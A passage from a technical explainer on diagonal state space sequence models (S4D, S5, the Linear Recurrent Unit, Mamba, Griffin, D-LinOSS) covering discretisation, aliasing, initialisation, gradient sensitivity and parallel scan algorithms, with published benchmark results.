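| 0.01 | 139 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.1 | 13.9 steps | 5 steps |

Mode 4 completes about 2.8 turns per half-life in every row. Δ stretches or compresses the whole kernel in time, so only a change in a_n can make a mode complete more cycles before it fades. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) criticises this because tuning a layer's memory also shifts its frequencies.

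The coupling is useful when the sampling rate changes. If a recording keeps only every second sample, each step covers twice as much time, and doubling Δ restores the original modes. Smith and colleagues trained S5 to recognise spoken words at 16,000 samples per second and tested it at 8,000 with a rescaled Δ. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.5%, compared with a fall from 96.2% to 91.8% for S4D-Inv and from 95.5% to 7.3% for an ordinary convolutional network with 26 million parameters.

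Δ can also vary to match irregular gaps between measurements. In another of Smith and colleagues' experiments, S5 estimated a pendulum's angle from 50 noisy images taken at irregular times. Its mean squared error was 0.0034 when Δ was set to the actual gaps and 0.0067 when Δ was constant.

Layers usually start with values of Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale. For Path-X, Gu and colleagues lowered the range to between 0.0001 and 0.01, which gives half-lives of 139 to 13,863 steps. Training also changes Δ. Gupta and colleagues found larger values after training on images and speech than on Pathfinder and Path-X, where distant inputs matter more. These results and the half-life formula both imply that larger Δ gives shorter memory, although Gupta and colleagues link it to longer memory in their text.

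To isolate the effect of Δ on frequency, Solozabal and colleagues trained a single layer to reproduce a noise signal with a delay of 1,000 steps. They set the real parts to zero so that no mode decayed. All S4D-Lin frequencies are multiples of π, so without decay the kernel repeats every 2/Δ steps. At Δ = 0.002 it repeats every 1,000 steps, and the layer learned the delay. At Δ = 0.003 it repeats every 667 steps, so the kernel can't have a single spike at step 1,000, and the reconstruction was poor.

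### Aliasing

If Δ is too large, different continuous frequencies produce the same mode. Under the zero-order hold, a mode turns by Δω radians per step. Adding a full turn of 2π to that angle leaves λ unchanged, so ω and ω + 2π/Δ are indistinguishable in the discrete layer. This is aliasing, which also makes a wheel on film appear to turn slowly or backwards.

Conjugate pairs tighten the limit. Each pair contains both Δω and −Δω, so an angle of Δω also gives the same pair as 2π − Δω. Every angle between π and 2π therefore has a twin between 0 and π. To be sure of avoiding duplicates, a layer needs

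|Δω| < π

for every mode.

For S4D-Lin, ω = πn, so the condition becomes n < 1/Δ. All 32 modes satisfy it at Δ = 0.01, but only modes 0 to 9 do at Δ = 0.1, with mode 10 exactly at the limit. Mode 11 then turns by 1.1π per step, which is the same as −0.9π, so it duplicates mode 9. Mode 12 duplicates mode 8, and so on. The 32 modes therefore have only 11 distinct frequencies, and since they all decay at the same rate, the layer can produce no more kernels than it could with 11 modes.

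The duplicates are exact because 1/Δ is a whole number here. At Δ = 0.07, the folded frequencies fall between the others, so the modes remain distinct, but the folded ones no longer have the frequencies given by ω. With the usual starting range for Δ, about a quarter of S4D-Lin channels begin with at least one folded mode.

The bilinear formula maps different values of a_n to different values of λ_n, so it doesn't fold frequencies. It squeezes high frequencies together just below the limit and slows the decay of those modes. At Δ = 0.1, mode 31 of S4D-Lin has a half-life of 14 steps under the zero-order hold and 343 steps under the bilinear formula. All S4D-Lin modes therefore start with the same half-life only under the zero-order hold.

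### The ablations of 2022

Gu and colleagues tested these choices one at a time in small networks with four layers and about 100,000 parameters. The tasks were classifying colour images pixel by pixel, recognising 35 spoken words from raw audio, and estimating blood oxygen from medical sensor signals. The starting eigenvalues made the most difference:

| Start | Images, accuracy (%) | Speech, accuracy (%) | Blood oxygen, error |
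|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | 85.1 | 90.7 | 0.128 |
| Frequencies × 0.01 | 77.9 | 88.7 | 0.168 |
| Frequencies × 100 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 0.205 |
| Random frequencies, same range | 84.7 | 87.6 | 0.127 |
| Random decay rates | 84.4 | 89.8 | 0.139 |
| Both random | 83.8 | 84.8 | 0.135 |

On images, the range of the frequencies mattered more than their exact spacing. On speech, randomising the frequencies within the right range lowered the score more than dividing them all by 100. A fully random diagonal matrix scored 6.3 percentage points below S4D-Inv on images and 2.0 points below it on speech.

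Gupta and colleagues had already found larger drops in accuracy when DSS started from random matrices. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 72.1% on greyscale images and from 87.8% to chance on Path-X. They drew the real and imaginary parts of each eigenvalue from a standard normal distribution, so about half the modes started out growing and nearly all the frequencies were below 3. Because both problems were present at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of growing modes from that of a narrow range of frequencies.

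The remaining choices mattered much less:

| Choice | Images (%) | Speech (%) | Blood oxygen, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 85.2 | 89.5 | 0.119 |
| Zero-order hold | 85.0 | 89.9 | 0.130 |
| b_n left at 1 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 0.136 |
| b_n trained | 85.4 | 90.3 | 0.127 |

The two discretisations each scored 92.1% on Path-X. Leaving b_n at 1 gave 91.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. Removing the constraint on the real part gave 92.3%, but Gu and colleagues still recommend the constraint because it guarantees stability.

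A good score doesn't show that a network's eigenvalues have adapted to the data, so its trained modes may not be worth interpreting. When Gu and colleagues froze A and B at their S4D-Lin starting values, accuracy on images fell only from 85.8% to 85.0%, so a network can evidently do well on images with modes it never learned. On speech, accuracy fell much further, from 89.6% to 75.6%.

### Where these models stand now

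In 2025, Solozabal and colleagues reached 96.0% on Path-X with S4D-Lin by choosing Δ to suit the task. S4D-Lin had failed on Path-X in 2022, while S4D-Inv reached 92.8%, which suggested that S4D-Lin's evenly spaced frequencies were unsuitable for very long sequences. Solozabal and colleagues also proposed S4D-DFouT, an initialization that places the eigenvalues directly in discrete time, to make the choice of Δ less critical. In their comparison, S5 still scores higher than every S4D variant on five of the six Long Range Arena tasks.

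According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these layers, diagonal matrices reduce expressiveness by limiting interactions between the state's dimensions. But they reduce expressiveness only in layers whose transition matrix changes with the input.

Mamba is the most prominent model based on S4D's design. It also uses the zero-order hold but computes Δ, B and C from the current input. This helps with language but not with every long sequence. In 2024, Amo Alonso and colleagues trained Mamba's recurrence on the Long Range Arena, where it averaged 66.6%, compared with 85.7% for the best published S4D results. When they moved its eigenvalues closer to the unit circle, which lengthens memory in time-invariant layers, it performed considerably worse or failed to learn, and they could not explain why.

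## Building the modes in discrete time with the Linear Recurrent Unit

S4D defines its modes in continuous time and then converts them to steps. The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) skips the conversion and learns the discrete eigenvalues λ_n directly:

x_{n,k} = λ_n x_{n,k-1} + γ_n (B u_k)_n, with λ_n = exp(−exp(ν_n) + iθ_n)

Here ν_n sets the decay of mode n, θ_n is its angle and γ_n scales its input. Orvieto and colleagues arrived at this design by changing an ordinary recurrent network one step at a time. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and each row keeps the changes above it.

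| Recurrence | Images (sCIFAR) | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, linear | 72.2 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 | chance | chance |
| Diagonal | 86.5 | 58.8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | chance | chance |
| λ = exp(−ν + iθ) | 85.4 | 60.5 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 65.4 | chance |
| λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ) | 87.2 | 59.4 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 93.5 | chance |
| Start on a ring | 88.1 | 59.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 94.4 | chance |
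| Scale the input by γ | 89.0 | 60.2 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

In the Pathfinder task, a model must decide whether a dashed line connects two points in an image of 1,024 pixels, and Path-X is a larger version with 16,384 pixels. The Path-X score in the last row also required small starting angles.

### From a dense matrix to a diagonal one

The first row is for the network without tanh, which already beat the version with tanh. Orvieto and colleagues also compared the two on a much simpler problem, in which a one-layer network learns a single kernel of length 100. The linear network converged faster at every learning rate they tried, even though a tanh network can represent such kernels too.

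The dense matrix starts with Glorot initialization, in which every entry is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/N. The circular law, a theorem about random matrices, implies that the matrix's eigenvalues spread evenly over the unit disk as N grows. Orvieto and colleagues therefore replaced the matrix with N complex eigenvalues drawn uniformly from the disk, so that the two networks would start with the same spectrum.

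The match is only approximate at practical sizes. According to *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025), the eigenvalues of a large real Glorot matrix all lie inside the unit circle with probability about 0.61. An eigenvalue of 1.01 amplifies an input by a factor of about 27,000 over 1,024 steps. Eigenvalues drawn from the disk never exceed 1 in magnitude, so the diagonal network is more stable at the start of training, and its matrix is also simpler.

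It also has somewhat more capacity, because its N modes don't have to form conjugate pairs and so carry as much information as 2N real numbers. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gain of 14 percentage points on images. The better explanation, given below, concerns training.

### Keeping every mode stable

If a layer stores λ as a real and an imaginary part, changing only the angle requires adjusting both numbers together. This suits Adam, the usual optimiser, poorly because Adam sets a separate step size for each parameter and works best when the parameters have separate effects. Writing λ = exp(−ν + iθ) gives the size and the angle one parameter each. On Pathfinder, this change raised accuracy from chance to 65.4%, but with a standard error of 9 points over three runs.

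Training can still push ν below zero and make the mode grow. The LRU prevents this with a second exponential, λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ), which is S4D's formula with Δ fixed at 1. With this change, accuracy on Pathfinder rose to 93.5%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

The decay rate is now exp(ν), so the half-life is ln 2 / exp(ν) steps. Lowering ν by 2.3 makes the half-life about ten times longer, whether it starts at 6.9 steps or 69.

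The final LRU also stores the logarithm of θ, which keeps the angle positive. This does not limit what the layer can compute, because a mode with angle −θ contributes the same real output as a mode with angle θ and the conjugate weight.

### Starting on a ring

Drawing uniformly from the disk gives most modes short memories. Half of the disk's area lies within a radius of 0.707, where the half-life is at most two steps. Only 2% lies beyond 0.99, so a layer with 384 modes, the number used for images, starts with about eight modes whose half-life exceeds 69 steps.

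Orvieto and colleagues instead draw the eigenvalues evenly from a ring between radii r_min and r_max. The angle is uniform, but the radius can't be, because the outer part of a ring has more area than the inner part. The share of the ring's area that lies within radius r is

F(r) = (r² − r_min²) / (r_max² − r_min²).

To draw a radius with this distribution, take a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, set F(r) = u and solve for r:

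r² = u (r_max² − r_min²) + r_min²

The decay rate is −ln r = −½ ln(u (r_max² − r_min²) + r_min²), and ν is initialized to its logarithm. For a ring with radii from 0.9 to 0.999, the half-lives range from 6.6 to 693 steps, with a median of about 14.

The ring helps only if the modes are stable. These are the accuracies on images with r_min = 0.9:

| r_max | exp(−ν + iθ) | exp(−exp(ν) + iθ) | With γ as well |
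|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| 0.99 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| 0.999 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

The stable form performs slightly worse than the unconstrained one when memories are short, but it helps when the modes are initialized close to the unit circle.

Training can also move the modes away from where they started. In *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023), a one-layer network learned to imitate a dynamical system, and successful training pushed the eigenvalues slightly inwards. Some of the paper's theory favours eigenvalue magnitudes very close to 1, and starting training there did help.

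### Scaling the input

Modes near the unit circle accumulate a lot of input. Suppose the input is white noise, meaning independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and b = 1. The state is

x_k = u_k + λ u_{k-1} + λ² u_{k-2} + ...

To get the average of |x_k|², multiply this sum by its complex conjugate. Products of inputs from different steps average to zero, which leaves

E|x_k|² = 1 + |λ|² + |λ|⁴ + ... = 1 / (1 − |λ|²).

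For |λ| = 0.99, this is 1/0.0199, or about 50. The LRU compensates by multiplying the input by γ = √(1 − |λ|²), about 0.14 here, which brings the average back to 1.

| \|λ\| | Half-life in steps | Average of \|x\|² | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 500 | 0.045 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 5,000 | 0.014 |

For a whole ring, r² is uniform between r_min² and r_max², and averaging 1/(1 − r²) over that range gives

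ln((1 − r_min²) / (1 − r_max²)) / (r_max² − r_min²).

This is 24 for the ring from 0.9 to 0.999. For Path-X, which needs a ring from 0.999 to 0.9999, it is about 1,280.

This formula only sets the starting value of γ, which is then trained. Recomputing γ from λ at every training step worked about as well. γ_n multiplies b_n, so it is part of the mode weight, and anyone reading weights from a trained LRU has to include it.

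White noise is a convenient assumption, but real inputs often change slowly. With a constant input of 1, a non-rotating mode with λ = 0.99 settles at 100 without γ and still reaches 14 with it. S4D's discretisation scales the input down further. Under S4D's usual initialisation, a mode with the same λ has Δ ≈ 0.02, and the zero-order hold multiplies its input by roughly Δ, so the mode settles at 2. However, its typical size under white noise is then only 0.14.

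Orvieto and colleagues consider this scaling one of discretisation's main contributions. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced S4D's exact input factor with Δ, and it didn't fall when they used separate parameters for the Δ in the input factor and the Δ in λ. Their view fits the earlier result that DSS dropped to chance on Path-X without its input factor.

### Small starting angles for Path-X

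On Path-X, the network generalised only when Orvieto and colleagues both scaled the input by γ and restricted the starting angles to between 0 and π/10, which gave 94.2% accuracy. With neither change, the network started with a high loss and stayed at chance on both the training and the test data. With γ alone, it began to fit the training data but remained at chance on the test data. Restricting the angles without using γ also failed.

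With uniform angles, half the modes have a period of four steps or less. A mode with a half-life of 6,931 steps and a period of 4 completes more than 1,700 cycles before its size halves. Orvieto and colleagues argue that such modes respond to local oscillations in the input, so the network learns accidental patterns instead of the overall shape. The restriction gives every mode an initial period of at least 20 steps. The training curves in the paper are consistent with this explanation, but Orvieto and colleagues don't test it separately.

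S4D gets small angles automatically. With Δ = 0.001 and 128 modes, S4D-Lin starts with angles from 0 to about π/8 and sizes of 0.9995. In the LRU, angle and size can be set independently, and on the other five tasks it used the full range of angles.

### Comparison with S4D and S5

Orvieto and colleagues trained all three layers in the same network:

| | LRU | S4D | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 89.0 | 91.5 | 88.8 |
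| ListOps | 60.2 | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| Text | 89.4 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| Retrieval | 89.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Pathfinder | 95.1 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Path-X | 94.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| Average | 86.3 | 86.6 | 85.7 |

The LRU performs about as well as the others overall, although S4D is clearly better on images and Path-X. S5's published results average 87.8, about 2 points above this run, so the LRU's small lead over S5 may not mean much. The LRU's ring was also tuned for each task. The experiments do show that a layer can solve Path-X without HiPPO or a continuous-time model, which was the paper's aim. The LRU and S5 were also close in *Rotation-free Online Handwritten Character Recognition Using Linear Recurrent Units* (Ling, Yu and Yang, 2026), where they recognised parts of Chinese characters with accuracies of 93.4% and 93.2%.

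On images, the diagonal network trained about eight times faster than a dense ReLU network, because a parallel scan can compute its states together. The LRU was between 1.9 times (on ListOps) and 29 times (on Text) as fast as a dense tanh network, and about as fast as S5 on every task.

### Why long memories are hard to train

The gradients of recurrent networks, which are the derivatives an optimiser uses to update each parameter, are known to be badly behaved. If |λ| exceeds 1, the effect of an early state on a later one explodes. Keeping |λ| below 1 prevents this, but Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) show in *Recurrent neural networks* that another problem remains, which they call the curse of memory.

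The same λ acts at every step, so a small change in it affects the state again and again, and a long memory retains all of those effects. Take a mode with a real λ and write s_k for the derivative of x_k with respect to λ. Differentiating x_k = λ x_{k-1} + u_k gives

s_k = λ s_{k-1} + x_{k-1}.

So s accumulates the state in the same way that the state accumulates the input. For white noise, the average of s² is

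(1 + λ²) / (1 − λ²)³,

which grows much faster than the state's own 1/(1 − λ²). At λ = 0.99 it is about 250,000. Inputs that change slowly make it larger still.

The LRU's two adjustments cancel this growth almost exactly. Scaling by γ removes one factor of 1 − λ². Training ν instead of λ removes the other two, because near the unit circle a given change in ν moves λ by an amount proportional to 1 − λ. The table applies the formula to white noise, treating γ as a constant:

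| \|λ\| | Sensitivity to λ | Sensitivity to ν, with γ | Sensitivity to θ, with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 264 | 0.45 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 251,000 | 0.50 | 4,900 |
| 0.999 | 250 million | 0.50 | 499,000 |

The last column shows that the LRU doesn't fix the sensitivity to a mode's angle. If the angle is wrong by 0.01 radians, the mode's phase is wrong by one radian after 100 steps, when a mode with a long memory is still large. Storing ln θ helps only when the angle is small. Zucchet and Orvieto considered tying the angle's parameter to the mode's size, which would keep the sensitivity constant, but found that this made learning worse. They also fed sentences to untrained networks with four recurrent layers. As |λ| approached 1, the gradients of all parameters grew in a plain complex diagonal network, but in the LRU only the gradients of the angles grew.

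Their main experiment helps explain the jump from 72.2% to 86.5% on images. They trained 64-unit networks to reproduce the outputs of random linear recurrences with 10 units. When the data required long memory, the LRU did far better than a dense linear network, with a tenth of the parameters. Most of the improvement came from restricting the dense matrix to small blocks along the diagonal, while the exponential form and γ added less.

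The sensitivity remains in diagonal form. Zucchet and Orvieto compared dense and diagonal networks with four units by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Both networks had similarly steep directions, but each one in the diagonal network involved only a few parameters, so Adam could take small steps for those and larger ones for the rest. In the dense network, the steep directions involved many parameters, and Adam had to take small steps everywhere.

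This advantage weakens when eigenvalues are close together, as they are in larger layers, because the effects of similar modes are hard to separate. Zucchet and Orvieto suggest that this is why the exponential form helped more in the LRU's original experiments than in theirs.

### Real or complex modes

Angles are hard to learn, so a layer might do better without them. In *Griffin*, De, Smith and colleagues (2024) used real modes, which have no angles to learn, in language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their recurrent layer keeps the LRU's input scaling and starts its modes close to 1. It is also selective, because a gate r_t between 0 and 1, computed from the current input, multiplies each mode's decay rate. A mode with a half-life of 69 steps at r_t = 1 has a half-life of 690 steps at r_t = 0.1. De and colleagues found that complex modes didn't help with language, but recommended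 testing them on other kinds of data.

In time-invariant layers, real modes are provably much weaker than complex ones. *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues, 2024) considers a single complex mode that rotates noticeably at each step and has a half-life of at least t steps. A layer with real modes needs at least about t/9 of them to match that mode's kernel over t steps. For t = 900, it needs at least about 99.

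The argument is based on counting sign changes. If we take only every second step, each real eigenvalue is replaced by its square, so even the negative ones give plain decay. A sum of n decaying exponentials can cross zero at most n − 1 times, but the complex mode's kernel keeps crossing zero for as long as it lasts.

Adding more real modes doesn't solve the problem, because their weights may have to be enormous. For a real layer to closely match the kernel of a 49-step delay over 100 steps, its number of modes multiplied by its largest weight must be at least 3.5 trillion. With a thousand modes, some weight must exceed three billion, and the modes must then cancel almost perfectly. HiPPO's real eigenvalues caused the same trouble. A complex layer can produce the delay exactly with 100 modes and small weights by spacing its eigenvalues evenly around a circle, as in a Fourier transform.

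Ran-Milo and colleagues confirmed this in training. When a real layer with 1,024 modes had to match only 32 steps, its lowest error was 0.77 for a delay and 0.81 for a simple oscillation, on a scale where a kernel of all zeros scores 1. Complex layers learned the same kernels closely, including versions with up to 256 steps. Some oscillations are easy for real modes, though, such as the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, which a single mode near −1 produces.

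These proofs don't cover selective layers such as Griffin's. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments with selective layers, complex modes helped on some tasks, while real modes did as well or better on others. Mamba's designers had conjectured that complex modes suit continuous signals such as audio and that real modes are enough for text. Zucchet and Orvieto suggest instead that researchers have recently preferred real modes because angles are hard to learn.

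Mamba-3 brought rotation back to language models while keeping the added computation small. Lahoti and colleagues add up the rotations over time and apply the total to B and C, so the recurrence itself only computes real decay. But rotation doesn't help on every task. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) tested an extended Mamba-3 on a task with irregular timing. Removing the rotation made no difference on short sequences and improved average success on longer ones.

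### Oscillators with adjustable damping

A layer can also get complex modes from oscillators, each with a position and a velocity, like a weight on a spring. LinOSS, an earlier layer of this kind, has no friction term. One version never loses energy, so |λ| = 1 for every mode. The other loses energy only as a side effect of discretisation, and its eigenvalues satisfy |λ| = cos θ. In this second version, every mode with a period of 16 steps has a half-life of 8.8 steps, and the layer cannot learn a different half-life for that period.

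Boyer, Rusch and Rus (2025), in *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models*, add a learnable friction term G to each oscillator and call the result D-LinOSS:

x''(t) = −A x(t) − G x'(t) + B u(t)

Here A is the spring's stiffness. With a time step Δ, an oscillating mode has |λ| = 1/√(1 + ΔG). A can then set the angle of λ, so the mode can have any combination of decay and frequency inside the unit disk. Boyer and colleagues initialize the eigenvalues in a ring with radii from 0.9 to 1, as in the LRU, and compute A and G from them.

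On a signal that decays by a factor of 0.8 per step without oscillating, D-LinOSS had an average error of 0.00008, compared with 0.0008 and 0.00245 for the two versions of LinOSS. Neither version of LinOSS can produce this signal with a single mode.

The benefit on real data is less clear. Across six time-series classification datasets, D-LinOSS averaged 68.0% accuracy, the better LinOSS version 67.8% and the LRU 61.7%. On predicting heart rate from wearable sensors, D-LinOSS's squared error was about half the LRU's but only slightly below that of the better LinOSS version. Free damping can't explain the lead over the LRU, since the LRU's eigenvalues can already lie anywhere in the disk. The lead may come from an oscillator's smoother response, since it integrates its input twice. It may also come from differences in tuning, because Boyer and colleagues took the LRU's classification scores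 from an earlier study.

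## How a parallel scan computes every state

S4D can compute its output from a kernel, but S5 and the LRU compute the states themselves, for the whole sequence in parallel. Each state depends on the one before it, so computing them in order would take 1,023 successive updates for 1,024 steps, no matter how many processors the computer has. A parallel scan avoids this by combining steps with one another before computing the states they act on.

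### Merging two steps into one

For a single mode, each step replaces the current state h by λh + b. Here b stands for everything the step adds, which earlier sections wrote as b_n u_k. The pair (λ, b) describes the step completely. Taking step (λ₁, b₁) and then step (λ₂, b₂) gives

λ₂(λ₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (λ₂λ₁)h + (λ₂b₁ + b₂).

This has the same form as a single step, so one pair can describe both. Write the combination as

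(λ₂, b₂)∘(λ₁, b₁) = (λ₂λ₁, λ₂b₁ + b₂),

with the later step on the left. Combining steps 1 to k in this way gives a pair that turns the starting state into x_k. Since the starting state is zero, x_k is simply the second number of the pair.

A scan has to be free to group the steps however it likes, so the grouping must not affect the result. An operation with this property is associative. To check it, take three steps and merge the last two first:

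((λ₃, b₃)∘(λ₂, b₂))∘(λ₁, b₁) = (λ₃λ₂, λ₃b₂ + b₃)∘(λ₁, b₁) = (λ₃λ₂λ₁, λ₃λ₂b₁ + λ₃b₂ + b₃)

Merging the first two first gives the same pair:

(λ₃, b₃)∘((λ₂, b₂)∘(λ₁, b₁)) = (λ₃, b₃)∘(λ₂λ₁, λ₂b₁ + b₂) = (λ₃λ₂λ₁, λ₃λ₂b₁ + λ₃b₂ + b₃)

The equality is exact in algebra, though on a computer rounding can make the last digits differ.

The order of the steps still matters. With λ = 0.5, adding 1 and then 2 gives 2.5, while adding 2 and then 1 gives 2. Notation for the order varies between papers. Smith and colleagues put the earlier step on the left, so anyone copying their operator into code that expects the later step there will get the wrong states.

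A parallel scan doesn't work for an ordinary recurrent network with a tanh at every step, even though function composition is always associative. Any sequence of linear steps can be combined into a single pair, but two tanh steps don't combine into one tanh step, so the description of a long segment becomes as long as the segment itself.

One workaround is to guess the entire trajectory and refine it repeatedly. *PaPI* (Bizzi, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) does this for differential equations that have a linear and a nonlinear part. It computes the nonlinear terms at every time point from the current guess, treats them as inputs to a linear recurrence, and scans that recurrence to get a better trajectory. Eight repetitions were enough on five of the six test problems, and the other one needed 32.

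### Four steps by hand

Take λ = 0.5 and inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, each added to the state at full strength. One step at a time, the states are

- x₁ = 1
- x₂ = 0.5 · 1 + 2 = 2.5
- x₃ = 0.5 · 2.5 + 3 = 4.25
- x₄ = 0.5 · 4.25 + 4 = 6.125

Each line needs the result of the line above. Now start from the four pairs (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2), (0.5, 3) and (0.5, 4), and merge neighbours:

(0.5, 2)∘(0.5, 1) = (0.25, 2.5)

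(0.5, 4)∘(0.5, 3) = (0.25, 5.5)

Two processors can do these at the same time, because neither result depends on the other. Merging the two results gives

(0.25, 5.5)∘(0.25, 2.5) = (0.0625, 0.25 · 2.5 + 5.5) = (0.0625, 6.125),

which contains x₄. The first merge already gave x₂, and x₃ comes from combining (0.5, 3) with (0.25, 2.5), which another processor can do while the first computes x₄. The loop took three updates in a row. The scan took four combinations, but only two rounds.

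### The Hillis–Steele scan

In *Data Parallel Algorithms* (1986), Hillis and Steele described a simple scan for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. Every position combines its pair with the one d places earlier, and d doubles after each round:

```
s[k] = (λ, b_k) for k = 1, ..., L
d = 1
while d < L:
    old = copy of s
    for every k from d+1 to L, at the same time:
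        s[k] = old[k] ∘ old[k−d]
    d = 2·d
```

At the end, the second number of s[k] is x_k. The copy prevents one processor from overwriting a value that another still needs. For the example, the second numbers change as follows:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After d = 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| After d = 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 6.125 |

After r rounds, each entry covers the last 2^r steps, or all the steps so far if there are fewer. Ten rounds therefore cover 1,024 steps.

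Hillis and Steele point out that their algorithm needs an associative operation but not a commutative one, and that they ordered the operands accordingly. Their listing numbers positions from 0 and updates position k in round j only if k ≥ 2^j. The condition should be k ≥ 2^(j−1), which also matches the paper's count of active processors.

This scan's weakness is that it repeats work by building overlapping segments separately at many positions. For L = 1,024, its ten rounds contain 9,217 combinations.

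### Blelloch's up-and-down sweep

Guy Blelloch's 1990 scan reuses partial results across positions. An up-sweep merges neighbouring elements, then merges the results in the same way until one result covers the whole sequence. A down-sweep then passes each segment the combined result of everything before it.

```
s[k] = (λ, b_k) for k = 1, ..., L        (L a power of 2)

d = 1                                    (up-sweep)
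while d < L:
    for k = 2d, 4d, 6d, ..., L, at the same time:
        s[k] = s[k] ∘ s[k−d]
    d = 2·d

total = s[L]
s[L] = (1, 0)

d = L/2                                  (down-sweep)
while d ≥ 1:
    for k = 2d, 4d, 6d, ..., L, at the same time:
        left = s[k−d]
        s[k−d] = s[k]
        s[k] = left ∘ s[k]
    d = d/2
```

The pair (1, 0) is a step that changes nothing. It also serves as padding when L isn't a power of 2. The second numbers in the example are now:

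| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After the up-sweep | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 6.125 |
| After the reset | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Down-sweep, d = 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Down-sweep, d = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

The last row holds the state just before each step. Shifting the row one place to the left and putting the saved total, 6.125, at the end gives the usual states, which are those just after each step. *On The Performance of Prefix-Sum Parallel Kalman Filters and Smoothers on GPUs* (Särkkä and García-Fernández, 2025) instead combines every entry with its original input, which adds one round and L combinations.

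They also give a version of an older scan, published by Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer in 1980. It has the same up-sweep but goes straight to the states after each step, and it needs no second copy of the data. For 1,024 steps, the counts are:

| Method | Combinations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Hillis–Steele | 9,217 | 10 |
| Blelloch | 2,046 | 20 |
| Ladner–Fischer | 2,036 | 19 |

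An algorithm's work is the number of combinations it performs, and its depth is the number of rounds (Särkkä and García-Fernández call it the span). Work grows as L log L for Hillis–Steele but only as L for the other methods. Marc Snir proved that work and depth must add up to at least 2L − 2, which is 2,046 here. The loop's total equals that minimum and Ladner–Fischer's exceeds it by nine, so neither method's work or depth can be reduced much without increasing the other.

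### A limited number of processors

If every combination in a round had its own processor, the running time would depend only on the depth. With P processors, the time is also at least the work divided by P. Suppose each combination takes one unit of time and moving data takes none. With 100 processors and 1,024 steps, the Hillis–Steele scan takes 98 units and Blelloch's takes 36, even though Blelloch's has twice as many rounds. Särkkä and García-Fernández also found Blelloch's scan much faster in practice on graphics processors (GPUs).

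When the sequence is much longer than the number of processors, it makes more sense to divide it into p segments and give one to each processor. MIT's *Lecture 03 Parallel Prefix* describes a version for sums, and Martin and Cundy use a similar one for recurrences:

1. Each processor goes through its own segment and reduces it to a single pair.
2. The processors run a scan over these p pairs, which gives the state at the start of every segment.
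3. Each processor goes through its segment again from that state and writes down all the states.

A parallel scan over L steps on p processors takes about 2(L/p) + 2 log₂ p units of time. For 65,536 steps on 64 processors, that is 2,048 + 12 = 2,060 units, compared with 65,536 for the loop. The processors spend almost all of that time on ordinary sequential updates.

So 64 processors are about 32 times as fast as one by this count, because they go through the data twice. The real gain is smaller, since merging two pairs takes more arithmetic than updating a state. An update needs one multiplication and one addition per mode, and a merge also needs the product λ₂λ₁. Martin and Cundy therefore estimate the cost at 6N(L/p + log₂ p) operations for the scan and 2NL for the loop. The ratio is

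pL / (3(L + p log₂ p)),

which is 21 in this example. (The paper prints the formula without the p in front of the logarithm.) For very long sequences it approaches p/3, so the scan needs at least three processors to break even.

### What diagonalisation contributes

Nothing so far requires modes. The same definition works when λ is a full matrix A and b is a vector:

(A₂, b₂)∘(A₁, b₁) = (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂)

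The proof of associativity also works for matrices, because matrix multiplication is associative and distributes over addition. The difficulty is computing the product A₂A₁, which takes about N³ multiplications for dense N × N matrices. Updating a state takes only N², because it multiplies a matrix by a vector.

With N = 64, a dense combination takes 266,240 multiplications and a sequential update takes 4,096. Over 1,024 steps, the loop does about 4.2 million multiplications. Blelloch's scan has 20 rounds. If one processor handles each combination, those rounds take 5.3 million multiplications one after another, so the scan would be slower than the loop even with unlimited processors. Spreading each matrix product over many processors would speed up the scan, but its total work would still be 130 times that of the loop.

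Multiplying two diagonal matrices takes N multiplications and gives another diagonal matrix, so combining longer segments takes no more multiplications than combining short ones. Multiplying λ₂ by b₁ takes another N. A combination for 64 modes therefore needs 128 complex multiplications, or about 512 real ones. Smith and colleagues state that, with one processor per step, the scan takes time proportional to N³ log L for a dense matrix and N log L for a diagonal one. For 64 modes and 1,024 steps, the diagonal scan also stores 65,536 eigenvalues instead of the 4.2 million matrix entries that a dense scan holds.

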